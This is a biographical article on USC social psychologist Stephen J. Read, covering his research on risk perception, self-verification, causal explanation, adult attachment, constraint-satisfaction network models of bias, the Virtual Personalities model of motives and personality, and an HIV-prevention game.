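# Stephen J. Read: social psychologist and modeller of motivation at the University of Southern California

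## Training, posts and early experiments, 1974–1990

Stephen J. Read is a social psychologist at the University of Southern California (USC) who builds neural network models of how people judge one another, what motivates them and how personality works. He has also written a little about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an artificial system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. In 2017 and 2018 he published a journal article and a book chapter on the subject with David Jilk, Seth Herd and Randall O'Reilly. The article is about AGI built by imitating the essential computations of human cognition, and the chapter is about changes in the goals of intelligent agents. Read came to these topics through his work on human goals, which he had been doing for some thirty years.

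Read received a BA in psychology from Princeton in 1974 and a PhD in social psychology from the University of Texas at Austin in 1981, according to his USC biography. His doctoral supervisor was William Swann, whose vita (2020) lists Read as his first doctoral student, eight years before the next. Read then spent a year at Yale with Robert Abelson on a National Science Foundation fellowship, and two years at Northwestern with Reid Hastie on a National Institute of Mental Health fellowship. He joined USC in 1984 and has stayed there, becoming associate professor in 1990, full professor in 1998 and Mendel B. Silberberg Professor of Social Psychology in 2017.

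USC Dornsife's undated faculty profile, *Stephen Read*, lists the Silberberg chair as his current post and names him director of SANDLAB, a laboratory for the social and affective neuroscience of decision-making. The biography, which dates from when he was accepting students for 2024, adds that he headed the Social Psychology area. Neither page shows whether he still held these roles in late 2026. The profile also lists a fellowship of the Association for Psychological Science, dated 2005–2006, and memberships of the Cognitive Science Society, from 1986, and the Society for Text and Discourse, from 1988. The two memberships fit the interest in stories and computation that he developed after Texas.

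### What makes a risk acceptable

The earliest entry in USC Dornsife's *Publications* (2023), a list of Read's work, is "How safe is safe enough?" (1978), published three years before he received his doctorate. He was the fourth of five authors, after Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein and before Barbara Combs. The engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed inferring acceptable risk from economic data, on the assumption that society finds a roughly optimal balance of risk and benefit by trial and error. Read and his colleagues instead asked people directly.

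The 76 participants were members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands, according to a replication, *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016). Some judged the benefits to society of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power, and others judged the risk of dying from them. Each participant ranked the items, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item twice as risky as the lowest got a 20.

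Everyone then said whether the present risk of each item was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. They could also say that an item could acceptably be riskier. Dividing the perceived risk by this factor gives an acceptable level of risk. In the replication, for example, motor vehicles scored 50 for risk and people wanted them 7.9 times safer, which puts the acceptable level at about 6.3. Finally, the participants rated every item on nine seven-point scales, such as how voluntary the risk is, how new it is and how much people dread it.

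The 1978 participants saw little systematic relation between an activity's risks and benefits, and half of their judgements called for more safety. Once the team adjusted the risks to acceptable levels, though, participants tolerated somewhat more risk from more beneficial activities. The nine scales reduced to two dimensions: dread risk, which covers harms that feel catastrophic, fatal and frightening at gut level, and unknown risk, which covers harms that are new, delayed, involuntary and poorly understood. Together they help to explain why nuclear power can feel more dangerous than driving, although cars kill and injure far more people.

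Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in August 2013 with 75 people from across the United States. The ranking of the 30 items had hardly changed in 35 years, with a correlation between old and new of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit (1 would be a perfect match). Dread and uncertainty again accounted for the pattern, and dread now weighed more. The findings about acceptability were replicated much less closely.

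| | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that a risk should be lower | 50% | 25.8% |
| Judgements that a risk is acceptable as it is | 40% | 66.4% |
| Judgements that a risk could be higher | 10% | 7.7% |
| Correlation of perceived risk with the adjustment people wanted (benefit raters, risk raters) | 0.75, 0.66 | 0.25, 0.19 |
| Correlation of acceptable risk with perceived benefit (benefit raters, risk raters) | 0.31, 0.42 | −0.12, −0.19 |

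None of the 2013 correlations in the table is statistically significant. Part of the change may be because the later sample was more varied than the earlier group of League members and their husbands, and its members agreed with one another less. The 1978 account of how people perceive risk has lasted, but the evidence that they trade risk against benefit was modest and did not reappear in 2013.

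### Feedback that fits

At Texas, Read moved into social cognition, the study of how people perceive, remember and explain themselves and others. In 1981 he and Swann published two articles on what Swann calls self-verification, proposing that people look for feedback that confirms what they already believe about themselves. Under the rival theory, self-enhancement, people want to hear good things whatever they think of themselves. The two theories predict the same behaviour in people who think well of themselves, but self-verification implies that people who think badly of themselves should prefer criticism to praise.

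The 1981 work suggests that people seek feedback that confirms their self-image partly because they find it more informative. In one of the experiments, participants reported that they could learn more about themselves from such feedback than from feedback that contradicted their self-image. On this reading, people who dislike themselves may find criticism more believable than praise, whether or not they enjoy it.

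Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987) tested that distinction in *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*. They gave favourable or unfavourable feedback to people with positive or negative self-concepts, and measured separately how accurate the feedback seemed and how it made people feel. They hypothesised that people's thoughts about feedback depend on whether it matches their self-concept, while their feelings depend on whether it is favourable. About three decades after the first papers, Ayduk and co-authors credited self-verification theory with broad support across dozens of studies, and cited Swann and Read for the preference for feedback and partners that confirm people's self-concepts. Effects on feelings have been harder to demonstrate. Swann's 2020 vita lists a further self-verification paper in press.

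### From a single case to a causal story

Read's other early interest was how people explain events. The leading account came from Harold Kelley, who held that people reason somewhat like statisticians. To explain why Tom laughed at a comedian, an observer asks whether other people laughed too, whether Tom laughs at every comedian and whether he laughs at this one every time. In 1979 Read and Walter Stephan tried to combine Kelley's scheme with Bernard Weiner's model of how people explain success and failure.

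In "Once is enough", a sole-authored paper of 1983, Read argued that a single instance is enough for people to reason about causes, whereas Kelley's observer needs several observations to compare. Someone who has known one person to leave a particular firm in misery may well expect the next recruit to leave it too, and may have a theory of why. A sample of one is statistically weak, but people often have only one relevant case. Read's follow-up papers of 1984 and 1987 treated such judgements as analogies, in which ideas about causes help people decide whether an old case bears on a new one.

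That left open where the ideas about causes come from, and Abelson's work supplied an answer. In the 1970s he and the computer scientist Roger Schank had tried to describe what a reader, or a computer program, must know to understand a simple story. They argued that much of this knowledge comes in organised packages, which psychologists call knowledge structures. One kind is the script, a routine sequence such as eating in a restaurant. A reader who is told that Ann ordered soup and left a tip uses the script to assume that she ate the soup and paid for it. When no routine applies, people use plans, which are general knowledge about the steps that can lead to a goal.

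Read applied this to explanation in "Constructing causal scenarios" (1987). He argued that people explain behaviour by building a causal story, in which they work out what goal a person has, what brought the goal about and how each action serves a plan for reaching it. For example, a neighbour who never bakes might come home with flour, candles and a child's bicycle. An observer would learn little by asking Kelley's questions, such as whether other neighbours buy flour or whether this one buys it every week. Knowledge about birthdays is more useful because it supplies a goal, to give a child a good birthday, and a plan that includes both the cake and the present. The observer can also use it to infer things they have not seen, such as the child and a party at the weekend, but these inferences can be wrong.

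This account works well for a string of different actions that each happen once, but more than one story will usually fit them. The neighbour, for example, could instead be helping with a school raffle. An observer needs some way to choose among the stories, and from 1989 Read looked for one in network models of judgement.

Abelson's influence on Read outlasted the year at Yale. In 1984 Read wrote a handbook chapter with John Black and James Galambos on understanding stories and social situations, and in 1990 he and three co-authors published a study of the scripts that experts use to solve financial problems. He contributed to a volume in Abelson's honour in 1994 and wrote a tribute to Abelson's life and work with Ira Roseman in 2007. Goals, which were central to the 1987 argument, also became central to his long collaboration with Lynn Miller.

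### Attachment in dating couples

Attachment theory holds that small children form "working models" from the way their carers treat them. These are beliefs about whether other people will be there when needed and whether one deserves their care, and people carry them into later relationships. A working model is much like a knowledge structure, but more personal. Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver extended the theory to adult love in *Romantic love conceptualized as an attachment process* (1987). They asked people which of three short descriptions, secure, avoidant or anxious, suited them best.

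In *Adult Attachment, Working Models, and Relationship Quality in Dating Couples* (1990), Nancy Collins and Read considered this measure too blunt, because each description combined several feelings and respondents could not report being only a little anxious. Collins was Read's student, and the article grew partly out of her master's thesis. They broke the descriptions into separate statements, added some from research on infants and gave the resulting 21 items to 406 USC undergraduates. After analysis, they kept 18 items, which measured comfort with closeness, confidence that one can depend on others, and anxiety about being abandoned or unloved. When 101 of the students took the test again two months later, the scores for closeness and dependence were fairly stable (correlations of 0.68 and 0.71). Anxiety scores were less stable (0.52), perhaps because they reflect how a particular relationship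 is going.

A second study compared the scores with people's wider beliefs. Anxious students thought less of themselves and were more prone to obsessive, dependent love (a correlation of 0.52). Students who remembered their mothers as warm were more confident that they could depend on others (0.41). Collins and Read warned that such memories can be inaccurate or biased.

The third study covered 71 dating couples, who had been together for an average of 17 months. Students in a research methods class recruited the couples from among their friends, and the partners filled in their questionnaires independently. People comfortable with closeness tended to have partners who were comfortable with it too (0.34). Anxious people showed no tendency to pair up with each other (0.04), but anxious women tended to be with men who disliked closeness. Men were less satisfied when their girlfriends were anxious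 (−0.37), while women were more satisfied when their boyfriends were comfortable with closeness (0.25) and also found such men more dependable (0.42).

The kind of partner people were dating was also linked to how they described their parents, but only the parent of the opposite sex. Men who described their mothers as cold were more likely to be dating anxious women (0.33). Women who described their fathers as warm were more likely to be dating men who felt able to depend on others (0.31). Collins and Read suggested that this parent may serve as a model or analogy for later relationships, which looks much like the reasoning from a single instance that Read had written about in 1983. They also cited Read's 1981 papers with Swann for the idea that people re-create familiar relationships to keep their view of themselves consistent.

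Because the correlations were moderate at best and the couples had formed before the study began, Collins and Read drew no firm conclusion about how people choose partners. They also pointed out that a woman's anxiety could as easily be the result of a distant boyfriend as the cause of trouble with him. Few of the participants were very anxious, and only 6 of the 142 placed themselves in the anxious group on Hazan and Shaver's measure.

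Later research has supported the general findings. Lumen Learning's *Which of the following best describes you in your romantic relationships?*, a textbook page, cites a 1996 study of more than 83 heterosexual couples in which secure men also tended to have secure partners. It also reports that people at speed-dating events show more interest in those who are more secure, which is evidence about partner choice that the 1990 design could not provide. Longitudinal studies, which do not have to rely on adults' memories of their parents, have strongly supported the claim that early relationships shape later ones.

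The questionnaire went into general use. Shaver (2000), in *The adult attachment interview and self reports of romantic attachment*, lists it among the self-report measures of adult attachment. Psychologists also study attachment through a long interview about childhood, and Shaver holds that the interview and the questionnaires measure different things, so their results should not be expected to agree closely. A score on the 1990 scale is best read as a description of how someone currently feels in romantic relationships, and only loosely as a record of how their parents treated them.

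## Network models of social judgement, from 1989

Read's work on causal stories had not settled how people choose between rival explanations of the same behaviour. In 1989 the philosopher Paul Thagard proposed an answer for science and law. His theory of explanatory coherence ranks explanations by how well a set of hypotheses and facts fits together, and he implemented it in a computer program called ECHO. Read and his USC colleague Lynn Miller wrote a commentary on Thagard's article, listed by USC Dornsife, that applied the theory to people and their relationships.

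Stories remained part of the account alongside the networks. SANDLAB's home page (2022) still compares making sense of other people to understanding a story. General knowledge provides the elements, and a network process combines them coherently.

### How a network settles

A connectionist, or neural network, model consists of simple units that pass activation to one another over links. In most of Read's models of judgement, a unit represents a whole idea, such as "she is planning a party", and its activation, between −1 and 1, shows how strongly the person accepts that idea. Links carry activation in both directions, and each has a weight that is positive between ideas that support each other and negative between ideas that compete.

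All the units update together in repeated cycles until their activations stop changing. Psychologists call this parallel constraint satisfaction. Each link is a constraint on which ideas should go together, and the network moves towards a pattern that satisfies the constraints as well as possible.

On every cycle, ECHO multiplies the activation of each linked unit by the weight of the link and adds up the results to get a unit's net input. The unit's new activation is then:

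- old × (1 − decay) + net × (1 − old), if the net input is positive
- old × (1 − decay) + net × (old + 1), if the net input is negative

Decay makes a unit's activation fade when nothing supports it. The final bracket in each line shrinks as the activation nears its limit, which keeps it between −1 and 1.

An invented example uses the neighbour who comes home with candles and a child's bicycle. A birthday (explanation A) accounts for both facts, while a school raffle (explanation B) accounts only for the bicycle, as a prize. The two facts stay at 1, and both explanations start at 0. Each supporting link has a weight of 0.1, the link between the rival explanations has a weight of −0.2, and decay is 0.05.

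| Cycle | Birthday (A) | Raffle (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.334 | 0.149 |
| 3 | 0.431 | 0.170 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.173 |
| 5 | 0.561 | 0.163 |
| Settled | 0.864 | −0.593 |

In the second cycle, for instance, the raffle gains 0.1 from the bicycle and loses 0.04 to the birthday (0.2 × 0.2). Its net input is 0.06, so its new activation is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.9, or 0.149. By the fifth cycle the birthday's activation has passed 0.5, so it subtracts more from the raffle than the bicycle adds. The raffle's activation drops below zero in the tenth cycle, although the evidence for it has not changed.

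In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read (2023) take a simple measure of coherence from the physicist John Hopfield's work on networks. It is the sum, over every linked pair, of the two activations multiplied by the weight of the link. In the example, the total is 0.046 after one cycle, 0.110 after five and 0.216 once the network settles.

### Choosing between explanations

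In *Explanatory Coherence in the Construction of Mental Models of Others*, Read and Miller (1993) describe social understanding in two steps. Seeing an action first brings many ideas to mind, with little check on whether they are consistent. The network then settles into a stable state, and the ideas that remain highly active carry over to help interpret the next action.

Thagard's principles determine which explanation wins. An explanation gains activation from each fact it covers, so broader explanations gain more. Simpler ones also gain more, because hypotheses that are needed jointly to explain a fact have to share the activation it sends. An explanation also gains if something else explains it, as when a person's upbringing explains a trait, or if a similar explanation works in a similar case. This use of similar cases gave the analogies that Read had studied in the 1980s a place in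 the network. Unexplained facts and good rival explanations count against an explanation.

ECHO balances these principles without a separate rule. If a single hypothesis and a pair of hypotheses explain the same two facts, ECHO favours the single one. As facts that only the pair can explain accumulate, ECHO eventually favours the pair.

Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall tested the principles on everyday explanations in 1993. In one scenario, a woman has gained weight, feels tired and has an upset stomach. She might have stopped exercising, caught glandular fever and picked up a stomach virus, or she might be pregnant, which would explain all three symptoms. Participants preferred the pregnancy to the three separate causes, as the principles of breadth and simplicity predict. They also thought better of an explanation when something else explained it in turn, and less of it when there was a strong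 alternative. These results support the theory, but one pregnancy is also more probable than three unrelated troubles at once, so participants could have chosen it by estimating probabilities alone.

Other researchers doubted that anyone could weigh a very large network, such as all the evidence in a trial, at once. Read and Miller agreed, and suggested that people judge coherence piece by piece and that the ideas they attend to most send and receive the most activation.

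### An old idea with a new mechanism

In 1997 Read, Eric Vanman and Miller published a review that linked these networks to Gestalt psychology. This early twentieth-century school held that people perceive organised wholes, and that the meaning of each part depends on the rest. Fritz Heider and Leon Festinger applied this idea to social psychology in their theories of cognitive consistency, which propose that people adjust their beliefs and feelings until they fit together.

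A small study that Heider reported in 1958 illustrates the idea. In its scenario, Bob thinks Jim is stupid and a bore, then discovers that Jim wrote some poems Bob admires. Asked how Bob would react, 46% of participants said he would think better of Jim and 29% said he would think worse of the poems. Most of the others resolved the clash in another way, such as doubting that Jim was the author.

Work on consistency theories had largely stopped by the early 1970s. Read, Snow and Simon (2003), in *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning*, say this was because the theories could not represent rich situations or formally calculate consistency. The 1997 review argued that constraint satisfaction networks can do both. In a network, what happens to each idea depends on all the others, a settled state corresponds to the Gestalt psychologists' "good" form, and the parts change as the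 whole takes shape. Simon and Holyoak (2002), in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition*, also present the networks as a revival of consistency theory. Abelson, Read's mentor at Yale, was one of the original consistency theorists, and Read and Miller had already made a version of the argument in their 1994 chapter in his honour. They edited a book on connectionist models of social behaviour in 1998.

### Evidence that shifts to fit a verdict

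If links run both ways, a conclusion should change how people see the evidence for it. The standard models of judgement do not allow for this effect. In Bayesian models, for example, people combine the probabilities of separate pieces of evidence, and the emerging conclusion does not change how they weigh each piece.

Dan Simon, a legal scholar and psychologist at USC, had already tested the idea with Keith Holyoak. In their 1999 study, participants rated six points of dispute separately, then saw them again as part of a libel case. Correlations between participants' first ratings and their eventual verdict ranged from −0.03 to 0.42. For ratings made after they had decided the case, the correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.69.

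Simon, Chadwick Snow and Read extended this work in 2004 in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, using a complicated legal case. As participants moved towards a verdict, their views of the evidence shifted to support it. This happened even when the researchers varied the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof, which changed how many people chose each verdict. Participants who changed their minds about the verdict also changed their view of the facts.

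One version of the case concerned an employee accused of theft. Adding DNA evidence against him led to more guilty verdicts, but it also changed what participants thought of an eyewitness and an alibi, and whether they thought the employee held a grudge. Some of this is reasonable, because a witness who picks out a guilty man has probably seen him. Other changes are harder to defend. The employee had suddenly paid off a debt and said the money came from his sister, who ran a flower shop and dealt in cash. Adding the DNA evidence also changed participants' views on whether flower businesses usually deal in cash.

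In a 2003 paper, Read, Snow and Simon described two related online experiments. In one, 334 people answered questions about short, unconnected scenes, worked through 20 verbal analogies as a distraction, and then read about a murder case that contained the same elements as the scenes. Of these, 36.4% voted to convict. Those who convicted saw the evidence as more incriminating than they had at first, and those who acquitted saw it as less so. Their general beliefs, such as how accurate eyewitnesses are, shifted in the same directions, but less.

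In the other experiment, 183 people decided whether they would spend $50 on an engagement present for a friend whose relationship might not last. Again, their reading of the facts moved towards their decision. Contrary to prediction, their general beliefs about relationships did not shift, and telling some participants that the task measured their social intelligence, which should have made them think harder, did not strengthen the effect.

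People don't seem to notice these shifts. When participants in related studies tried to recall their first ratings, they gave figures close to their latest ones, even when they could earn money for accuracy.

In 2015 Simon, Douglas Stenstrom and Read added emotion to this research. Participants judged a student accused of cheating in an exam, and half of them learned that a drunk driver had killed her brother. Those participants felt more sympathy for her and read the facts as more favourable to her. Another experiment gave some participants a reason to side with the university, and their judgements moved against her. A network model of the case matched the average ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.68.

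### Attitudes and the problem of fitting

Brian Monroe and Read extended the approach to attitudes in 2008. Their model, Attitudes as Constraint Satisfaction, treats an attitude as a network of linked beliefs and evaluations. How someone feels about a thing depends on where the network settles. In their simulations, more processing time could make an attitude more extreme, even with no new information. This fits earlier findings by the psychologist Abraham Tesser that just thinking about something can polarise people's attitudes to it. Similarly, in the birthday example, an observer would still half believe in the raffle after five cycles but would reject it after more.

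The main objection to such models is that a modeller who knows the result can usually find a network that reproduces it. In the birthday example, raising the weight of the raffle's only supporting link from 0.1 to 0.3 reverses the outcome, and the network settles with the raffle at 0.81 and the birthday at 0.43. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for the model if the modeller could choose the weights after seeing the result.

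Green and Vervaeke (1996), in *What Kind of Explanation, If Any, Is a Connectionist Net?*, ask more broadly in what sense dozens of nodes and hundreds of connections explain anything. *Connectionist modeling and theorizing* (1998), a reply to Green, locates the theory in the general properties of networks, not in particular units or links. For Read's models, the important properties are two-way influence and settling. They imply that, across a wide range of weights, evidence will shift towards a conclusion and one new fact will change people's view of other facts. Experiments can contradict such predictions, and the couples study contradicted two. Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff (2025), in *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning*, also point to work by Marc Jekel and colleagues, who in 2018 used a network model to derive a new prediction about which information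 people look for next. This answers Green and Vervaeke well for the general theory, but less well for any single simulation that a modeller built after seeing the data.

In *Causal Explanation as Constraint Satisfaction*, Van Overwalle (1997) argued that ECHO was the wrong tool for causal explanation and proposed a feedforward network, in which activation runs in only one direction. Read and J. A. Montoya answered in 1999 with a feedback network that learns its weights from experience. They argued that their network can reproduce discounting, in which finding one cause makes people doubt another, and that a feedforward network cannot.

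### A general account of bias

Simon and Read's article, published online in November 2023 and in print in 2025, is the most ambitious version of this work. One catalogue lists 188 biases in human reasoning, and psychologists have mostly explained them one at a time. Simon and Read propose that many of them come from coherence-based reasoning, their name for reaching conclusions through constraint satisfaction. This usually works well, and it is how readers make out a smudged word. But it favours whatever fits together best, so people may adjust their other judgements to fit a strong prior belief, a wish or a mood. Bob's two solutions are equally coherent, but only thinking better of Jim is good reasoning, because a poem's quality does not depend on who wrote it.

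Their main demonstration uses a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it does not. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing and better conducted, and came to hold its original view more strongly. Simon and Read ran ECHO on a supporter's beliefs, with one weight for all the supporting links (0.04) and one for all the conflicting links (−0.06), which left little room for tuning. A special unit representing the existing attitude was fixed at 1, and every other belief started at 0.01. When the network settled, "well done" had a value of 0.28 for the study that agreed with the supporter and −0.28 for the other. The human ratings were less symmetrical in one of the four conditions, but the overall pattern matched.

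Simon and Read concluded that participants in the coherence experiments were biased while deliberating, whereas many psychologists attribute bias to quick intuitions that slower thinking fails to correct. More thought, they suggested, might even make the bias worse. Their theory covers tasks in which people combine several considerations into one conclusion, but it does little to explain where those considerations come from. They had fitted their model only to the 1979 study and their own data, and they invited others to test it more widely.

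The closest competing account came from Aileen Oeberst and Roland Imhoff, who in 2023 traced 17 biases to a few basic beliefs, such as "I make correct assessments of the world", and a tendency to process information consistently with them. Simon and Read objected that this account leaves out motivation and emotion and has no underlying mechanism. Oeberst and colleagues replied in 2025 that the two accounts are compatible and that theirs may be a special case of coherence-based reasoning. When a belief is strong, people should interpret new information to fit it, and when it is weaker, both the belief and the interpretation may change. They noted that most studies measure only one of these changes, so the proposal still needs testing.

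Other researchers have begun to use the theory. *The critical role of emotional communication for motivated reasoning* (2024) presents it as an alternative to Bayesian accounts, and *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like* (2025) draws on it to study how jurors' feelings affect their grasp of a case. Simon and Read say their model need not conflict with Bayesian ones, because Bayesian models describe the calculation and theirs describes how brain-like hardware carries it out. They added that they knew of no Bayesian analysis that covered as many biases. *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* (2026) now offers a broad one, in which people give too much weight either to their prior beliefs or to new evidence. Confirmation bias fits both theories, so a better test would be a case like the flower shop, where a new fact changes beliefs on which it has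 almost no logical bearing.

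## Motives and personality: the work with Lynn Miller, from 1987

Read and Lynn C. Miller have published together since 1987. Their work is about people's motives and how these combine to form a personality, whereas Read's network models of judgement describe how observers work out what other people want. Miller belongs to both USC's psychology department and its Annenberg School for Communication and Journalism, according to USC Dornsife's page on Read's modelling research, *Neural Network Models* (2023).

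### Traits as bundles of goals

Read and Miller's earliest joint work in USC Dornsife's list of publications is a chapter on self-disclosure, "Why am I telling you this?" (1987). In it they argued that a trait is a combination of goals, plans, resources and beliefs, with the goals at its centre. A sociable man, for example, wants company, knows he can get it by inviting colleagues to lunch, has the time and believes they will accept. Someone who wants company just as much but expects a refusal may eat alone and look unsociable. On this account, people differ largely in which goals are active most of the time.

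Read, D. K. Jones and Miller tested part of the idea in 1990. Acts that express the same trait often look very different, as lending money and holding a ladder do, though both are helpful. Read and his colleagues argued that such acts express the same trait because they serve the same goal. In their experiments, the better an act served the goal behind a trait, the more typical of the trait people judged it to be, and the more confidently they inferred the trait from it. This is evidence about how people understand words like "helpful", but it doesn't establish whether goals produce the behaviour.

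Read and Miller edited a 1998 book on connectionist models, and their own chapter in it was still about how people perceive one another. In 2002 they published a network model of how people themselves act.

### Inside the Virtual Personalities model

The network in Read and Miller's *Virtual Personalities* (2002) has an approach system, which responds to possible rewards, and an avoidance system, which responds to threats. A third system controls how strongly the other two are inhibited. The approach and avoidance systems each contain agentic goals, which concern a person's own achievements, and communal goals, which concern relations with others. By changing the network's settings, Read and Miller could create virtual people who behaved differently in the same situation.

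Sixteen years later, *The Virtual Personalities Neural Network Model* (Read, Brown and colleagues, 2018) described a larger version of the model with two sets of inputs. One represents the situation, such as food on a table or friends in a room, and the other represents the state of the body, such as hunger, tiredness or loneliness. Both feed into a set of motives. The approach motives include companionship, dominance and mating, and the avoidance motives include escaping physical harm and social rejection.

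The network activates a motive by multiplying the strength of the cue by the strength of the need, so either one does little without the other. Read and his colleagues took this rule from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who distinguishes wanting a reward from liking it. Wanting depends heavily on dopamine, while liking depends on the brain's opioids. The model includes only wanting.

The figures below are invented and describe one guest during a party and the next day. They leave out the rest of the network, which would change the exact values.

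| Moment | Wanting company (cue × need) | Wanting food (cue × need) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving at the party | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | Talks to people |
| Two hours later | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | Eats |
| Alone at home the next evening | 0 × 0.9 = 0 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | Goes out to find company |

The cues at the party stay the same, but two hours of conversation reduce the guest's need for company, so the guest now chooses food. In the last row, a lonely person in an empty flat has no cue for company, so multiplication alone would not lead them to look for any. The model therefore also links a strong need directly to behaviours for finding a better situation.

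Approach motives compete with one another for activation, and so do avoidance motives, but the two systems do not compete directly. The winning motives in each system pass activation to a layer of possible behaviours, where going over to a group of strangers might compete with staying by the door. The network carries out the most active behaviour. That changes the situation, the state of the body or both, and the cycle starts again. A separate part of the network, representing the brain's executive functions, can keep one goal active while others compete with it, as when a student keeps revising while friends are calling.

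Read's group builds the model in Leabra, a brain-based framework developed by Randall O'Reilly, with whom Read shared a research grant from 2015. The links in a Leabra network change with experience, so two virtual people with the same initial settings can develop different personalities if, for example, one learns that gatherings bring friendship and the other that they bring rejection. With enough practice, a behaviour can also become a habit, which a cue triggers without involving the motives. A rat that has pressed a lever for food many times may keep pressing it even when no longer hungry.

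### Stable people, changing behaviour

Personality psychologists usually describe people by their scores on five broad traits, the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The five come from factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of answers or behaviours that tend to go together across many people. The method does not explain why these groups exist. Read and Miller propose that they reflect how human motives are organised.

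In *A neural network model of the structure and dynamics of human personality* (2010), Read, Yang and colleagues tried this out with a network that could choose among 43 behaviours, such as telling jokes or working extra hard. More inhibition made it switch between behaviours less often. Changing the strength of particular goals produced narrower traits, such as sociability. When they strengthened two avoidance goals and made the avoidance system slightly more sensitive than the approach system, the network's behaviour became socially withdrawn, much like that of people who fear rejection.

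In *Virtual Personalities* (2017), a book chapter that shares its main title with the 2002 article, Read, Droutman and Miller tried to recover the Big Five personality traits from simulated behaviour. They trained a network to associate clusters of behaviour with different motives. They then simulated many people, who differed in the strength of their motives, in many situations, and ran a factor analysis on their behaviour. The resulting factors resembled the Big Five. In their account, extraversion reflects the approach system and neuroticism the avoidance system, while conscientiousness probably reflects inhibition and self-control.

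The same model also has to explain why people behave so inconsistently. The psychologist William Fleeson repeatedly asked people about their behaviour during their daily lives. He found clear average differences between them, but each person's behaviour varied across situations at least as much as people differed from each other. A 2017 article by Read, B. J. Smith, Vita Droutman and Miller, also called *Virtual Personalities*, used two computational models to show how a stable personality can produce such variation, because behaviour at any moment depends on what the situation offers, the state of the body and which motive is strongest.

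In the party example, if a second guest arrives with the same needs but an approach system half as sensitive, this guest's wanting for company is 0.36, half the first guest's 0.72. Two hours later, the first guest's wanting has dropped to 0.18. Anyone who compared that 0.18 with the second guest's 0.36 would wrongly conclude that the second guest was more sociable, and would need many observations of each to find the real difference.

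### A map of human motives

A model like this needs a list of motives, and psychologists have never agreed on one. Proposals have ranged from Abraham Maslow's five kinds of need to lists of several dozen. In 2001 Read, A. Chulef and David Walsh asked people to sort 135 motives into groups. *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* (Talevich, Read and colleagues, 2017) extended the list to 161. Many of the additions came from a study in which people read descriptions of individuals with 43 traits and listed the motives they thought such individuals would have. The earlier list had also contained few things people try to avoid, such as anxiety and rejection.

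The participants were 489 US residents aged 18 to 70, 330 of them women. Nearly half came from USC's psychology participant pool, and almost all the rest from a research website and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant dragged the 161 motives into groups on a screen, which took about 45 minutes. They were told to sort by similarity, ignoring their own values, and could make as many groups as they needed. Rating every possible pair instead would have required 12,880 judgements from each person.

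Talevich and her colleagues counted how often participants put each pair of motives together. A clustering program then joined the most similar motives into small groups and those groups into larger ones. The taxonomy has five levels, with 44 groups at the bottom and three at the top.

| Top-level group | Groups one level down |
|---|---|
| Meaning | Morality and virtue; religion and spirituality; self-actualisation |
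| Communion | Social relating; family; health; avoidance |
| Agency | Mastery and competence; financial and occupational success |

Psychologists had long distinguished agency from communion, as Read and Miller did in their 2002 model. Talevich and colleagues present the separate group for meaning as a new finding. One odd result is that power falls under communion, although wanting to lead or control others sounds more like agency. The researchers suggest that participants grouped it there because power, like friendship, involves other people.

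Unlike the Virtual Personalities model, the taxonomy also does not divide motives into approach and avoidance at the top level. Most avoidance motives are under communion, but avoiding failure is under agency, next to striving for perfection. The two structures can differ without contradiction because the sorting task measures which motives people think are similar in meaning, while the model's division comes from research on temperament and the brain. The taxonomy can therefore supply the model's list of motives but cannot confirm how the model arranges them. The taxonomy also depends partly on judgement, because the three senior authors chose the boundaries between levels through discussion. They had no data from outside the United States, and say that the structure will change as researchers add motives.

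*Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* (2021) defines motives more narrowly, as evolved mechanisms for pursuing goals over fairly short periods. It excludes autonomy and self-actualisation because it regards them as consciously planned objectives. Under that definition, the meaning branch would lose at least one of its three main groups.

The broader list has practical uses, however. Researchers can ask people how important each group of motives is to them and how much a decision would help or hinder those motives. R. Brougham and Walsh used the 2001 version to do this for retirement. The scores explained an extra 20% of the variation in older adults' retirement plans, beyond what age, health and wealth explained.

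### Virtual characters and games for HIV prevention

Read and Miller also used their work on motives to build virtual characters. From 2005 they worked with Wayne Zachary and others on PAC, the Personality-enabled Architecture for Cognition, which bases characters' personalities on underlying motives. A designer can make a character more timid by strengthening its avoidance motives, without writing separate instructions for every scene. One intended use was virtual reality training, where trainees need to practise with people who react differently. USC Dornsife lists papers on adding emotion and culture to such characters, and two from 2008 on controlling uncrewed vehicles through motives and emotions. A 2010 conference paper proposed the taxonomy as a source of motives for intelligent agents.

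The health project, SOLVE (Socially Optimized Learning in Virtual Environments), uses interactive media to help men who have sex with men negotiate safer sex. The first version was an interactive DVD, made between 2003 and 2008, with separate editions for Black, Hispanic and White men. An online 3D game followed. According to USC Dornsife, Miller led the main grant for it, $3.8 million from the National Institute of Mental Health, with Read and Paul Robert Appleby.

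In 2013 John Christensen, Miller, Read and three colleagues reported a randomised trial of the game, run entirely online among young men across the United States. The trial tested whether the game could reduce shame about sexual desire, and whether this would lead to less risky sex. Men who played reported a greater fall in shame than men on a waiting list, and larger falls predicted less unprotected sex at follow-up. The game's direct effect on unprotected sex was not statistically significant.

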